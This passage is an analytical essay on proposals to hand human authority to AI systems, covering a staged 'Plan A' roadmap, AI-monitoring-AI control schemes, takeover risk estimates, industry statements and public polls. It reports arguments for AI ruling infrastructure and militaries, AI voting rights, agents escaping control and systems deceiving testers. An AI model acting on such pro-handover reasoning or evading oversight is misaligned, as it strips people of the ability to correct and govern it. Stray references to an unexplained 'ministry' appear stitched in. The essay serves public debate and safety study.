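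A Japanese summary, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, sets out the stages.

| Period | Limit on AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2029–2030 | No new models, though existing ones stay in use | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–2035 | No better than the top human experts | AI and robots come to do about 85% of the work |
| 2035–2039 | The same | Researchers learn to train honest, altruistic systems and to verify that they are safe |
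| From 2040 | Governments relax the limits | AI advances to superintelligence and takes control of infrastructure and the armed forces |

The last stage requires that researchers have confirmed the systems are safe and that each generation of AI keeps vetting the next, presumably because people could not vet a superintelligence themselves.

A long chain of checks can fail at any link. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its values intact, the chance that 50 generations in a row will do so is only about 61 per cent. In research notes summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt address this by proposing to hand over authority only to systems that would make their successors more aligned, wiser and more competent than themselves. If the chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and halves with each generation, the chance that no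 generation fails is about 98 per cent, however many generations there are.

Nobody has yet shown that values would improve along such a chain. The notes also mostly concern a situation in which one careful company leads its rivals by a year or less and hands AI development over to its own systems. This situation is worse than Plan A, and Larsen and Greenblatt concede that its most likely result is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

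Plan A gives people a comfortable decade to prepare. By 2035, the American government pays each citizen about $1 million a year from the income of AI and robots. But people decide whether to hand authority to AI five years after losing most of their leverage as workers. A government that wanted to go ahead without their agreement would have little to fear from a strike, and their votes would protect them only if the government still obeyed the law.

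Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the plan is meant to keep the whole process reversible. Reversal is plausible while AI is no better than the best human experts, but much less so once AI controls the armed forces. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that he and the scenario's authors would prefer a slower handover than the one it describes.

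### The case for handing over

One argument for handing authority to AI is that it would make better decisions. An essay from the research group Forethought proposes giving authority to AI systems that reflect on moral philosophy. It argues that they would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly, and less likely to cause a moral catastrophe. Whole societies once considered slavery normal, so people today could be making an equally serious mistake without noticing.

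The essay also responds to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise people. It argues that the future may contain vast numbers of digital minds, which may have no say in how they live if people keep all the authority. One form of handover would give AI systems basic political rights. This argument will persuade only those who accept that digital minds can have interests. Giving AI systems votes also poses a practical problem because software can copy itself, and a system that registered eighty billion copies could outvote eight billion people.

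A handover might also end a dangerous rivalry. ITmedia reports the plan's warning that countries expecting a rival to dominate them with AI have a strong motive to attack first, by sabotaging data centres or even going to war. Treaties reduce that motive but may not last. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, notes that American and Russian limits on nuclear arms held for a few decades and then expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If both governments had inspected a common AI system and neither could alter it, peace would no longer depend on trust between them, but neither could overrule the system.

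Alexander argues against simply holding AI at a safe level for fifty years, partly because the agreement would probably collapse before then. Inspectors might miss about 1.5 per cent of a country's chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using these could set off an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and methods also keep improving, so people might eventually train a dangerous system on equipment small enough to hide anywhere.

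How sure people should be before handing authority to an AI depends on how long they could safely wait. Suppose handing it to a good system is worth 100 and handing it to a bad one is worth 0. Staying in charge is worth 80 if an agreement to hold back survives, and 20 if it collapses into a race.

| Risk that the agreement collapses | Value of staying in charge | Hand over only if more than this sure of the system |
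|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74 | 74% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% |

In the discussion below Mowshowitz's post, a member of the Plan A team put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50 per cent. If that is right, people might be justified in handing authority to an AI system they thought only slightly more likely than not to be trustworthy. Anyone who wants a handover for other reasons therefore has a motive to exaggerate how unstable the deal is.

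### Consent and self-government

Teslo, a scientist and writer, asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. She doesn't see what democracy would mean for people who live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Alexander's condition for handing over authority is that "we" are satisfied the AI is aligned, but the people best placed to check this work for a handful of companies, and the result would bind everyone else.

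She reports that a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories told her he didn't prefer permanent rule by AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. She doesn't name him, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote. Her account is good evidence that some people in the industry think this way, but it doesn't tell us much about how many do. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is only her impression of the people around her.

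Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, objects to handing authority to AI on grounds of legitimacy. He says advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should not trade self-government for efficiency or security even if the claim is true. He applies the same argument to government by AI.

Some of the usual objections to autocrats, such as that they steal, favour their relatives and start wars to stay in office, would not apply to a truly benevolent AI system. Amodei's argument still holds because it is about who has the right to decide. Its implications are less clear if a majority votes for a handover. Voters who could take power back at the next election would still be governing themselves, even if a machine did most of the work. If the handover were permanent, they would be using their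 right to govern themselves to give it up.

Taking power back would also require people able to use it. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* compares human skill at making decisions to a stock that runs down unless people replenish it. People may not notice the decline, because they can write convincing reviews of a machine's work long after they can no longer do it themselves. A successful handover makes this worse, since keeping human experts in practice then looks like a waste of money. A country that wanted the option of reversing a handover would have to spend that money anyway, which the ministry did not do.

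### Authority that nobody decides to give up

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, thinks people could lose authority without choosing to give it up. In a lecture at Harvard in the autumn of 2026, he described a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people could, even with AI's help. Human managers only slow such a company down, so competition pushes its owners to stop interfering. Across a whole economy, this leads to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

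Ball thinks many people in the AI industry would never argue for handing authority to AI but still treat the loss of human authority as more or less inevitable, because they can't describe any other stable future with superintelligence. He calls this the "silent consensus".

Ball rejects handing authority to AI. He expects machines to become more intelligent than people, so he bases people's claim to be in charge on their having built the civilisation at stake. A citizen does not lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. This is an argument about who ought to be in charge, and someone could accept it entirely but still have to dismiss their company's human managers to avoid bankruptcy.

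Larsen and Greenblatt expect a similar drift inside AI companies. They think companies will increase their systems' abilities too fast and put off a deliberate handover because they want to keep people involved. People will then become too slow to follow what the systems are doing, and authority will pass to the systems anyway, without anyone having checked that the systems were ready. Larsen and Greenblatt would prefer a company to choose the moment and prepare for it. The drift that Ball warns about can therefore also serve as an argument for handover if it is unavoidable, but Ball denies that it is.

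### Opponents who still want superintelligence

Mowshowitz also dislikes a handover, but he thinks opponents who still want to build superintelligence have no workable plan. In his view, the alternatives he has seen either involve something worse or would soon fail, except for not building superintelligence in the first place. Plan A considers a version of this last option, called Plan S (for shutdown), but rejects it on the expectation that an agreement to stop completely would not last.

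Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works at OpenAI, has proposed that people stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. They would also keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, so that no misaligned system became capable enough to endanger the world.

Whether this works depends on how fast the monitors and the agents improve. Suppose monitors can handle agents up to a capability of 100, and research raises that ceiling by 50% a year. If the agents start at 50 and double every year, they outgrow the monitors in less than two and a half years. If they also improve by 50% a year, the agents never outgrow the monitors. Barak's proposal therefore needs a limit on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz points out that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one. Barak thinks people will lose control on the present path.

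Plan A has a similar weakness. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argues that millions of AI agents as able as the best human experts would escape control long before 2040, whatever the rules were. The member of the Plan A team replied that inspectors would see all legal research, and that a secret project would have only about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. They put the chance of such a project reaching the level of top experts undetected before 2040 at about 10 per cent. But this estimate covers only hidden projects, and the commenter was mainly worried about agents deployed openly.

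*Machine god metaphors eat your brain* rejects the assumption, shared by supporters of handover and many of their opponents, that AI will become godlike. It observes that the AI Futures Project's two scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, make nearly the same prediction about how godlike AI will become and differ mainly in how well it is aligned. The essay finds neither scenario convincing and instead views AI as a social and cultural technology. If that is right, nobody will have to decide whether to hand authority to a machine god. The gradual loss of human authority that Ball describes could still happen, though, because it requires only systems good enough to make human managers a burden.

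### The statements of November 2026

In late November 2026, Madison Mills of Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that people at Anthropic commonly thought superintelligent systems should make some of humanity's decisions, and that executives at rival companies increasingly objected to this. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the Axios report also described a slide, several years old and revealed in a lawsuit, that summed up Anthropic's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

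Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that he had consistently called for democratic processes to govern AI. He said he opposed AI running the world but had mixed views about AI doing whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

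The report and the denial could both be accurate, because Axios described a view common among Anthropic's staff about only some decisions, while Amodei spoke mainly for himself and about government as a whole. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubted had been fully approved. Williams does not believe the denial. He argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

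Most of those who took part in the argument that autumn work for companies with a stake in it.

| Speaker | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Opposes government by AI | Heads Anthropic, which was going public that month |
| Jan Leike | Rejects the silent consensus | Works on alignment at Anthropic |
| Sam Altman | Made remarks that the commentator Andrew Curran took as veiled attacks on Amodei | Heads OpenAI, a close competitor of Anthropic |
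| Elon Musk | Expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives | Has companies that make AI models and brain implants |
| Dean Ball and Boaz Barak | Want people to stay in charge | Work at OpenAI |

A company selling shares has an obvious reason to deny that it plans to put a machine in charge of humanity, and its competitors have one to suggest that it does. Such statements are therefore weak evidence of what any of the companies would do with a superintelligence.

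Musk's position is the least comforting, and he seems to hold it as much in spite of his interests as because of them. His remark repeats the comparison with pets that *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970. Teslo adds that Musk has described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for humanity, its "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). But he has also backed technology to connect human brains to computers, so that people might keep up.

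### Which people would be in control

"Human control" could mean control by very few humans. *AI 2040* argues that if one company aligned its systems before anyone else, a tiny group, or perhaps a single person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Those systems would give their owners options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. The paper suggests that the heads of the leading companies understand this and carry on because each trusts himself more than his rivals.

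Someone with no control over a superintelligent system might reasonably prefer rule by a benevolent AI to rule by an unaccountable chief executive. This is probably the best argument for a handover, because it compares rule by AI with the kind of human rule people might actually get. But whoever trains the system largely decides its goals, so a chief executive who handed authority to an AI of his own design could keep shaping the world long after he stopped giving orders.

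Kokotajlo proposes choosing those values democratically. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him about his earlier scenario, he reasons that a handful of superintelligent systems would control everything from robot armies to the information people see, so public decisions about what the systems value would matter more than any election. He put humanity's chance of reaching such a future at about 25 to 30 per cent.

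Amodei has suggested joint oversight by several democratically elected governments. When CBS asked him in a September interview whether he would hand his company over to the government, he was unsure, and said that one government acting alone could abuse the technology just as easily as one company. A group of democracies would represent far more people than a board of directors does. But it would leave out China's 1.4 billion people, and their government would then have the same motive to attack that Plan A is meant to remove. Plan A includes China from the start, but this means sharing authority with a government that its own people can't vote out.

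*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that all these arrangements come too late, because nobody voted to build superintelligence. Anthropic once consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles for its Claude models, but decided for itself whether and how to use their answers. Amodei has said that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, though not yet, because legislatures are too slow. The equivalent in the ministry's case would be to ask citizens which districts should lose power first, but not whether they wanted the computer.

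### What researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers how likely people are to lose control permanently. In autumn 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, roughly 15 per cent of those it invited. It asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10 per cent.

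These answers can't both be right, because a failure to control AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could lead to disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that wording can double the typical estimate. The researchers know a lot about how to build AI systems, but that doesn't necessarily make them good at predicting what societies will do with those systems.

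The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. Someone who expects people to live in comfort under a machine they can't overrule might answer 90 per cent, or 1 per cent if she doesn't consider that severe. The survey therefore can't show how likely researchers think a handover is, or whether they would welcome one. Its answers date from early in the present boom, and AI Impacts published a newer edition in September 2026.

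### What the public wants

Polls bear more directly on Teslo's question about consent. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults. Half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation.

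The 64 per cent figure combines two groups who disagree about handover. Those who would never allow superhuman AI reject handover completely, while those who want proof of safety first might accept Plan A, which is supposed to provide it. But even the second group may take "controllable" to mean that people keep the power to overrule the system, which a full handover would remove. An organisation that campaigns on the subject also has an interest in how it words and combines the answers.

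Williams says that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public, and both polls make this plausible. But neither poll included a choice between a careful handover and continued human rule with a high risk of war. Opinion might change if people came to believe that those were the only choices, or if they had lived for ten years with a computer that kept the power on without interruption.

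A poll can measure whether people agree to hand authority to an AI system, but not whether the system is safe. A majority could vote for a system that had deceived everyone who tested it. It could also reject one that would have served people well, and in Amodei's view it would have the right to do so. Both polls also surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the people a handover would affect.
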